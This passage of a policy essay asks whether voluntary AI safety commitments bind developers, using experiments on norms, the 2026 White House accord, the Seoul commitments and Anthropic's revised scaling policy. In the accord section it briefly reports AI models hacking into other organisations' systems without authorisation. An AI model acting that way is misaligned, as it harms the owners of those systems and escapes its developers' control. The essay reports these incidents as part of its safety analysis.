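value of giving way = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = $0.30

value of insisting = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −$0.10

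A player should give way even if they think the spinner is ridiculous. The experiment is good evidence that a public message can trigger a reason to act by changing what people expect.

After the last round, the players rated the fairness of their opponents' choices from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3 when an opponent followed the message and 4.5 when the opponent didn't. Players were especially critical of opponents who insisted when the message was to give way. They may have been right, because both players had the same chance of being the winner before each spin, and if everyone followed the spinner they would earn $1 a round on average, compared with 50 cents if everyone chose at random. Someone who follows the spinner only when it favours them takes advantage of people who follow it every time. But this argument depends on the spinner being impartial, so a company that always loses under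 a committee's recommendations has much less reason to accept them as fair.

Recommendations can also help people divide a cost. Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, studied groups whose members received a shared benefit only if their contributions reached a threshold. Recommending how much each member should give made success significantly more likely when members valued the benefit differently, but had a less convincing effect when they valued it equally. An earlier experiment by Marks, Schansberg and Croson (1999), *Using suggested contributions in fundraising for public good*, found suggestions ineffective when members valued the benefit equally, probably because people in the same position can already see that they should split the cost equally. Developers of very different sizes have no such obvious way to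 split the cost of a shared incident database, so a committee's proposal could help them.

### Asking people to contribute at their own expense

*Behavioural Effects of Obligations* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2007) tested the effect of a stated requirement in a prisoner's dilemma with 108 students in Siena. The students played in groups of six, and each received 20 tokens. Each token put into a common fund paid 0.3 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.8 tokens in total but the contributor got back only 0.3.

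The researchers told each group that the required minimum contribution was 0, 4 or 16 tokens, though students could still give as little as they liked. They backed this with a weak incentive. Each student had a 1 in 12 chance of being audited, and anyone audited lost 1.2 tokens for every token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for every token above it. Whatever the minimum, the incentive was worth an average of 0.1 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token still lost a student 0.6 tokens on average, so a student who cared only about money would give nothing.

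| Required minimum | Average contribution | Average they expected others to give | Average they would give across all levels of giving by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

A minimum of 16 nearly doubled contributions, while a minimum of 4 made no significant difference, perhaps because students already gave more than that without one. The third column suggests that the minimum worked partly by changing what students expected others to give, as in the coordination games. The last column shows how much students said they would give for each whole-number average from 0 to 20 that the others might contribute. Students with the higher minimum still gave more, so the requirement seems to have changed their willingness to contribute as well as their expectations.

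This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the requirement. A student who gave 10 tokens risked a penalty when the minimum was 16 but had a chance of a reward when it was 0. The average value of giving one more token was the same in both cases, but many people mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Each minimum also had only one session, so the three groups of students may have differed in other ways.

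A later series of experiments partly answers the worry about penalties. *How laws affect behavior* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2014) found that a stated minimum had a sizeable effect even with no incentive behind it, and that it worked better with a weak incentive. But the effect may not last. *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008) found that a required minimum couldn't keep contributions up when people played repeatedly. Unexpectedly raising the minimum increased contributions again, but only temporarily.

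Other results are less favourable to unenforced rules. *What Makes Law to Change Behavior?* reports that messages about what is moral did not improve contributions. A small penalty had a lasting effect on its own, but only a temporary one when combined with a statement of what people should do. The proposed explanation is that the statement makes people notice how far others fall short of it, and people whose giving depends on others giving then stop. If a committee publishes a demanding standard that most developers ignore, it could discourage the few who would have followed it.

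A rule may work better when people choose it together than when someone imposes it on them. In a 2002 experiment by Tyran and Feld, which McAdams and Nadler describe, groups of three could vote for a deduction from the earnings of anyone who didn't contribute. The deduction was too small to make contributing pay. When a majority voted for it, contributions were three times as high as when there was no deduction or when the researchers imposed the same one. McAdams and Nadler suggest that voting for the rule signals to others that the voter intends to contribute. Developer A's endorsement of the standard might reassure its rivals in the same way, provided A would lose something by endorsing the standard and then ignoring it.

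In these games, someone who gives nothing only fails to help the group. *Laws and Norms* is closer to the prior safety duty because its participants could benefit themselves through actions that might impose losses on strangers. Making people liable for the harm strengthened considerate behaviour. The experiment included weak enforcement, under which the expected payments were too small to deter a selfish person. But a non-binding body cannot impose even weak liability.

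### Showing software developers a code of ethics

In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, influences ethical decisions in software development. The ACM had just updated the code for the first time since 1992. The researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and observed no effect.

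With 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were the same size and opinion on a scenario was evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points. The answers were also hypothetical, and the experiment predates today's AI models and the safety frameworks developers have written for them.

The result may have a simpler explanation, since much of the ACM code consists of general principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, that most developers presumably accepted already. Reading a code shouldn't change people's answers if it only records duties they already recognise. A better test of whether codes can change decisions would use a question that ordinary morality leaves open. For example, researchers could show half of the developers a code with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, then ask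 all of them when they would report one.

Developers may also know what they ought to do and be unable to do it. For the 2023 study *It's About Power*, David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who work on software and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Job insecurity and employers' incentives often limited what they could do about those concerns. The study wasn't an experiment, but it suggests that a better code of ethics for individual engineers may achieve little if their managers decide what to release.

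### Whether an act stays wrong when an authority permits it

Developmental psychologists use the *moral/conventional task*, which Elliot Turiel and others developed, to test whether people think a duty depends on an authority requiring it. A researcher tells a child about two acts, such as hitting a classmate and talking in class without raising a hand, and asks whether each would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even quite young children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. Researchers also ask how serious each act is, whether it would be wrong in another school, and why.

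Larry Nucci and Turiel asked Christian and Jewish children from religious communities similar questions about God. Most said that stealing would be wrong even if God had made no rule against it, but that working on the Sabbath would be all right without such a rule. On stealing, at least, these children agreed with Cudworth that the obligation doesn't come from a command.

The task closely resembles the removal test. A researcher could ask AI engineers whether, if a committee withdrew its recommendations, it would be acceptable to release a dangerous model untested or to use a different format for incident reports. If they condemned the untested release but accepted the different format, they would be treating the recommendation on testing as a record of an existing duty and the one on format as a specification.

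The main objection to the method is that people's answers may not sort acts into these two kinds. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues argued in 2007 that psychologists had relied too much on simple playground harms. They gave adults other cases, including a ship's officer who whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. People were far more willing to accept the whipping if it happened 300 years ago, when it was legal and customary, than if it happened today. So people don't always treat a harmful act as wrong regardless of the rules. Conversely, in earlier research in Brazil and the United States, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias found that many participants thought offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, were wrong everywhere.

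Defenders of the method can reply that permission sometimes changes the facts as well as the rules. A sailor who joins a ship knowing that officers whip drunkards is in a different position from one who has no reason to expect it. Similarly, if a committee withdrew a safety test, AI engineers might say that skipping it was acceptable because they assumed the test had turned out to be useless. The researcher would have to tell them that the risk was unchanged. Even then, their answers would show only what they believe about their duties, and people in the same industry can share a mistaken belief that suits them.

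### From individuals to companies

The coordination results probably apply to companies better than the other results do, because self-interest is enough to explain them. A company has as much reason as a student to avoid a damaging clash or an unreadable report. But McAdams and Nadler note that if one side expects to lose little from a fight, or values the prize enough, it will insist on getting its way whatever anyone recommends. A developer so large that everyone has to read its reports anyway may ignore the committee's format and wait for others to adopt its own.

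We should be more cautious about applying results to companies when those results depend on people giving up money to follow a rule. A company that follows a rule may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, a risk that participants in the traffic-light task didn't face. Companies also assign some staff to notice what a rule costs, and their managers may feel they have no right to sacrifice the owners' money to a voluntary standard. Robert Lund opposed the *Challenger* launch as an engineer but approved it after his boss asked him to think like a manager.

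Companies also have reasons to comply that anonymous participants lacked. They have reputations, deal with each other for years, and can sign contracts or invite inspectors in. These differences could make them more reliable than students, at least where outsiders can see what they do. The best evidence about which influences are stronger is what companies do after making a commitment.

Even if companies behaved like Gächter's participants, that might not be enough. If five developers each have a 60% chance of following a testing standard, and each decides independently, the chance that all five follow it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Having three of the five follow it may still be useful if the purpose is to make reports easy to compare, but patients need all five to test their models if one untested model could shut down a hospital.

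## What AI developers have signed and what they have done

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a short document that President Trump called "morally binding". Six executives signed it on 29 September 2026: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). Hindustan Times lists others who attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

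### The accord clause by clause

The first sentence, that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely", states the prior safety duty, which Microsoft and Amazon have as much as the signatories do. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) quotes Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praising the companies for "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The companies already had that responsibility, though this may be the first time they have acknowledged it in one document.

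The signatories then address every company that is "training and deploying frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that few companies train such models but many more deploy them. A hospital that runs a diagnostic service on someone else's model is arguably deploying it. The hospital must use the model carefully, but six technology companies' belief that everyone should have a new board committee doesn't oblige the hospital to set one up.

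The four layers of controls and audits come next. Republic World quotes each of them nearly in full.

| Layer | What each company undertakes to have | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking | Which tests to run, and which results should stop a release |
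| 2 | An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Who counts as independent, and what they may see and publish |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports | What the committee must do if managers disagree with it |

Most of these commitments specify one way to meet a duty that could be met in other ways. A careful company could, for example, have its board hear safety reports without a special committee. The commitment on hacking, however, records an existing duty, since developers already owed it to other people not to let their models break into those people's computers. Some signatories had recently had trouble fulfilling that duty. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026),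 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The signatories may also have promised more than they owed. They promised controls that "ensure" their models do not hack, whereas the prior safety duty requires only reasonable care. Suppose a developer tests a model thoroughly and it still breaks into a bank, using a method no expert had foreseen. The developer has met the prior safety duty, but it has not ensured the result it promised. A lenient reader could take the clause to mean controls that aim at this result, though the bank might fairly reply that companies use the word "ensure" to reassure people.

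The second layer is the easiest to satisfy on paper. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI already had staff who noticed the danger, but they lacked the power to make anyone act on it. The signatories did promise to "empower" their internal teams, but a company could consider that promise kept after giving its team a new title and a weekly meeting, without giving it that power.

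The third layer has a similar problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories never define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore hire a firm that helped design the controls it is assessing, or leave the worst dangers out of the assessment, and still claim to have done what a more scrupulous developer did. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use stated criteria and submit to outside review of their own work. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. But anyone can check her main point against the text, and Business Standard likewise found no common auditor and no single testing method in it.

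A vague promise is still a promise, and we can often tell when someone has broken one. If you promise to bring "something decent" to a dinner, people may disagree about whether your wine qualifies, but you have clearly broken the promise if you bring nothing. Similarly, a developer that promised an outside assessment has broken its word if it gets none, or if the assessor is its own subsidiary. In many cases between these and a thorough assessment, the developer will say that it complied and its critics will say that it didn't, and the accord provides no one to decide who is right.

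### Whether the signatories promised anything

Near the end, the signatories write that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. But they believe the steps are critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and they promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

Three features of the text suggest that "committed" expresses a promise here, rather than a state of mind, as when someone says she is committed to getting fit. The signatories say in some detail what they will do. They sign alongside one another. They also say that the four layers are meant to give each company, its customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended. Scanlon's principle applies only when a speaker sets out to assure a listener who wants assurance, and here the signatories name their listeners.

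That sentence also helps show who can complain. Because the signatories addressed customers and the public as well as each other, they can't withdraw the assurance by agreeing among themselves to stop. The public can demand an explanation if a company stops, and people who reasonably relied on the assurance can demand more.

The signatories also said in advance, with the word "regardless", that it would make no difference whether Congress required an audit. A company that skips its audit therefore can't use the lack of a legal requirement as an excuse. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) notes that the accord sets no consequences for breaches, but most promises between friends carry no penalties either, and they still create moral obligations.

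Trump's own words seem to have added little to the companies' obligations. When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Any obligation would have come from an assurance the companies had already given the public, and he couldn't create one by describing them as bound. But he may have helped listeners to take the document as a promise. None of the executives standing beside him is reported to have corrected him, so the companies would now find it harder to say that they meant something weaker.

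### From September to December

Trump soon set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to decide within 120 days how the government should handle the technology. It held its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, will run a working group on the accord. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but that same week its leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, poor corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility".

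The companies had promised to correct problems, but none of the four layers obliges them to notify the government. The warning about late notification therefore goes beyond what they promised, though it may still be reasonable. If a model is loose in a hospital's network, officials who hear about it on the first day can warn other hospitals, and a developer that keeps quiet may be breaching its prior safety duty. Another of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a reporting system. Once it exists, developers will have an easy and obvious way to notify officials, and the system will have triggered a more definite duty than the task force's leaders could create by saying what they wouldn't tolerate.

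On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX, which now owns xAI, taking xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

- By 31 December 2026, the companies would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they would put internal controls in place.
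- By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each would "aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The dates make the promise easier to check, because a company that has no auditor by January will have a much weaker excuse for still looking. But hiring an auditor does not mean that an audit will soon follow. The order of the dates is also odd, since an auditor hired in December would have no agreed minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The weakest wording applies to the committee that is supposed to find out whether the company has complied. The company promises only to aim to have this committee meet, so it could claim to have kept that promise even if the committee never met.

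Crowell & Moring point out that many AI developers already had internal safety teams. For those companies, the removal test shows little change in the second layer. They would have had the teams without the accord, although disbanding them would now break a promise.

### How other documents describe their own force

Other documents addressed to AI developers state more explicitly how far they bind anyone. The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies had accepted them by then, and four more joined later. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems.

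| Document | Wording about its force | Position of a developer that hasn't adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies are "committed" whether or not the law requires it | Responsible for safety anyway |
| Seoul commitments | Companies "undertake" to follow "voluntary commitments" | Not mentioned |
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Free to ignore it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements that an organisation "shall" meet if it claims to conform | Free to make no such claim |

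The ISO standard has the most demanding language, but its "shall" requirements apply only to companies that choose to adopt it. If a developer wants an accredited certificate, an auditor will check whether it has met the requirements, and a developer that advertises conformity without having met them deceives its customers. Even a developer that adopts the standard has a good deal of freedom, because it goes through a list of possible controls and may leave some out if it gives its reasons.

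NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the mildest in tone. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so a company that uses it must decide for itself how much danger is too much. But if an AI system presents catastrophic risks, then under the framework its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage those risks. A company can hardly treat that as optional just because the framework is voluntary, since the prior safety duty would require the same thing if NIST had never published anything.

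The Seoul text is the closest to the White House accord, but it goes much further on when to hold back a model. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. No clause of the White House accord requires anyone to hold anything back. The Seoul companies can still avoid this limit, because each sets its own thresholds and its approach may "evolve" so long as it explains the changes publicly.

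Companies and their critics have already disagreed over what the Seoul text requires. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, and some weeks later it published the document describing the model's safety tests. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2025) reports that 60 British parliamentarians considered this a breach of the commitments, which call for companies to be open about how they test their models. Google said it was honouring them. It had called the early version "experimental", and the Seoul text doesn't specify whether an experimental model that anyone can use counts as deployed.

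We can avoid the argument over the word by asking what the publication was for. If outsiders need the results to judge whether the model is safe to use, they need them when they start using it, whatever the company calls the release. On that reading, Google published them late. It may not have exposed anyone to unreasonable risk, though, because it could have run every necessary test and only been slow to write up the results.

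### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The best evidence on whether companies keep such commitments comes from an earlier set. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how far the 16 companies had visibly kept these commitments by the end of 2024.

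The commitments contained no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording as far as they could. The commitment on testing became three questions, about internal testing, external testing and the range of risks covered. They then searched the companies' own reports, policies and blog posts for answers, and used an AI search tool to help find documents they had missed. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that the answer was yes. Scoring 16 companies took 480 decisions.

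The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The six highest scorers, all at 60% or more, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Early signatories also tended to score higher than late ones.

The companies scored lowest on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

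Five of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord are in the study:

| Accord signatory | Overall score on the 2023 commitments | Score for protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Above zero |
| Anthropic | At least 60% | Above zero |
| Google | At least 60% | Above zero |
| Meta | At least 60% | Zero |
| Nvidia | Outside the top six | Zero |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | Not scored |

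Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was to publish information, so the 53% figure does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company that guards its model weights well may keep its methods secret to avoid helping thieves. Some companies may also have scored zero because the commitment hardly applied to them. Several signatories mostly use other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect, and Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking the same of every company. The 17% figure therefore combines companies that neglected security, companies that kept their security measures private and companies that had little to secure.

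The scores could also be too generous. A company earned a point by documenting a practice, so it could score well on security even if it ran its security programme badly. Larger companies have more staff to write such documentation, which might explain some of the Forum members' lead.

A deeper limit for the question of obligation is that the study's scores don't show whether a company acted because of its commitments. OpenAI would get the same score whether it tested its models because it had promised to, because customers asked for the results, or because its engineers thought it reckless not to. Wang and colleagues are aware of this limit and recommend that companies report within six months what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they acted differently than they would have without it. This is close to the removal test.

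The wording of the 2023 commitments may also have exempted some companies. The July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company could train a model as capable and as dangerous as the best one on the market without the commitments applying to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither threshold has much to do with how dangerous a model is, and the prior safety duty has no such threshold.

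Later assessments found roughly similar results, though none repeats the study. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025. All 20 companies that accepted the Seoul commitments, at the summit or later, had agreed to publish one, and the deadline for the original 16 was the Paris summit in February 2025. This is a clearer test than a score out of 30, because the companies had promised to publish and not publishing was therefore a failure. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded companies' safety practices twice in 2025, and no company got better than a C+ overall in either round. Those grades reflect what the institute's reviewers think a responsible company should do, so a company could keep all its promises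 and still get a low grade.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put the necessary safety measures in place in time. Other developers later wrote similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

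Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make things worse. It argued that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do research on the most advanced models. The company also said that the science of measuring dangerous abilities was less clear than it had hoped, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements in its old policy without help from others. It replaced the pledge with published plans for improving safety, regular reports on the risks of its models, and a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

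Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually, with no single moment at which anyone had to stop. Other critics said that Anthropic had made the pledge when it required no sacrifice and withdrew it once it might.

The company's main reason depends partly on a fact that is hard to establish, namely how much of its business would go to a more dangerous rival. In an invented example, suppose that a developer's model carries a 2% chance of causing a disaster, that the rival's model would carry a 3% chance if it served all the same customers, and that risk rises in proportion to use. If *s* is the share of use that moves to the rival when the developer holds back, then

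risk if the developer releases = 2%

risk if the developer holds back = *s* × 3%

Releasing is safer only when *s* is more than two-thirds. If half the customers would switch and the rest would wait or do without, holding back reduces the risk to 1.5%. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than the developer's own, releasing is never safer. The example leaves out the chance that a release spurs rivals to hurry, which would be a further reason not to release. A company can easily persuade itself that *s* is close to 1, because it would lose money by holding the model back.

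Even a company that is right about *s* might not be entitled to release. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. He hates the idea, but if he declines, someone more zealous will take the job. Williams denied that this obviously settles what George should do, because each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions. The people a model endangers might say the same to its developer. But if releasing the model lowers the chance that any of them comes to harm, it is not clear what they would be complaining about. This argument would justify release only by a developer that could show outsiders good evidence for its figures, though it seems like a licence to companies that copy their rivals.

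Some duties did end with the pledge. If a model was safe enough for a careful company to release, but Anthropic hadn't yet installed a safeguard that its old policy required, only the pledge obliged Anthropic to pause. Anthropic had always said that it might revise the policy, and it announced the change and gave reasons, so it no longer owed people that pause once they had had time to adjust.

Other duties didn't end:

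- *The prior safety duty.* If releasing a model would put people at unreasonable risk, Anthropic must hold it back, as it would have had to if it had never written a policy.
- *The Seoul undertaking.* Anthropic had also agreed there not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. It can change its thresholds and explain why, but it can't get out of a joint commitment merely by editing a document of its own.
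- *Duties to those who relied on the pledge.* An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause has a complaint that a press release doesn't answer. So might a customer who chose its models for that reason. The company owes them at least an honest account of what changed.

A company can also use a pledge, unlike the prior safety duty, to decide in advance what it will do when its judgement is at its worst. Because Anthropic kept the right to weigh its competitors' progress, it will have to make a difficult estimate just when it most wants a particular answer. Losing that advance commitment was probably the most serious drawback of the change, although nobody can claim to be owed it.

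A company can hold a model back without a pledge requiring it to. MercoPress, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of one of its models over safety concerns the day before the accord was signed.

### The promise to let evaluators in

Earlier in September 2026, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on how fast to develop AI, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever other developers did. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to match this commitment.

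Anthropic's pledge is unconditional, so OpenAI's inaction would not excuse it. OpenAI's pledge to *match* Anthropic is naturally read as conditional on there being something to match. If Anthropic never admitted an evaluator, OpenAI could claim to have kept its pledge. If Anthropic admits two evaluators and lets them see everything, OpenAI is obliged to do the same, however inconvenient. This gives Anthropic a reason to go first and to do it properly, since the quality of its arrangement determines what OpenAI is obliged to do.

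Neither company could plead that the law forbids giving an evaluator workspace and system access. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and suggest that the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. A developer that agrees with its rivals to slow down may be at risk from such suits, but it can give an evaluator access without their agreement.

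The December milestones don't show whether either company has kept this pledge. CNA's report mentions an external auditor for each signatory but no embedded evaluators, and hiring an auditor is not the same as embedding evaluators. An auditor may visit once a year and read what the company has prepared, whereas an evaluator working inside the company can notice that staff have stopped running a test. Signs that the companies had carried out the pledge would be the evaluators' names, a description of what they can see, and a report of theirs with findings unwelcome to the company. Desai similarly argues that the independence of audits is tested when an assessor finds something unwelcome.

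### Whether a company can have authority over itself

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". MercoPress also quotes Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, who warned that self-regulation could mean "only minimal safeguards". These remarks raise the broader objection that rules a company sets for itself lack everything that normally makes an authority legitimate.

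Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign isn't subject to his own laws, because anyone who can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A developer that can rewrite its framework at any time seems to be in the same position. It also does poorly by the other standards that people apply to authorities. On Raz's account, an authority has to be a better guide to people's reasons than they are themselves, and a company can't be a better guide than itself. Another standard is whether those affected had a say, and most of the people whom a dangerous model might hurt have never heard of the framework.

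Rules that a company wrote when no launch was approaching may be a better guide than its judgement just before one, which weakens the point about Raz. But this works only if the company's managers can't easily change those rules, which raises Hobbes's objection again.

The best reply is that a commitment can bind without being an exercise of authority. When you promise a friend that you will repay a loan, you owe her the money because of what you told her, and only she can release you. Neither you nor she needs legitimate authority over you. Hobbes's remark was about someone bound only to himself. It applies to a framework that a company keeps to itself, but not to one that it shows to customers to win their business, or to an accord that six companies signed in front of the press to give the public confidence.

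The reply does not answer much of the criticism. A promise binds a company only to what it promised, so a company that promised little owes little because of its promise. Other people also need not accept a company's definition of what is safe enough. If the six companies agreed that a 5% chance of disabling a hospital was acceptable, they would owe each other what they had agreed, but the hospital would have no reason to accept the figure. Weatherall's complaint is therefore a strong argument for having somebody else write the rules, but it does little to excuse a company that breaks the rules it wrote.

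### What broken commitments show

Suppose that by February 2027 only three of the six signatories have hired an auditor. The accord could still be morally binding, though cynics will say it never was, since half the companies ignored it. A promise has to be in force for someone to break it, and if failure to comply cancelled an obligation, nobody could ever violate one.

The prior safety duty also applies whatever a company's rivals do, so a poor average score for the industry is no defence.

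Duties that come only from a cooperative practice are more fragile, because they depend on most participants continuing to follow its rules. A signatory that hired an auditor could no longer accuse a seventh company of taking advantage of the industry's good reputation, because little of the practice would remain, but it could still complain to the three companies that broke their word to it.

Here secrecy can do as much damage as neglect. Suppose that six developers all pay for outside evaluations, and each is willing to continue as long as it can see at least three others doing so. Only three publish their results. Each of those three can see only two others, so they stop. The other three can then see no one continuing, so they stop too. The practice collapses because three developers did not publish, even though all six were complying and willing to continue.

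In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues gave 11 companies zero for protecting model weights, but they couldn't tell whether those companies had neglected security or just not disclosed what they did. The companies' competitors couldn't tell either. A developer that had spent heavily on security would have found little sign that most of the others had done the same. It would still have had a duty to keep a dangerous model away from thieves, but if someone had asked it to spend more for the sake of a common standard, it could have truthfully answered that it saw no evidence of one.
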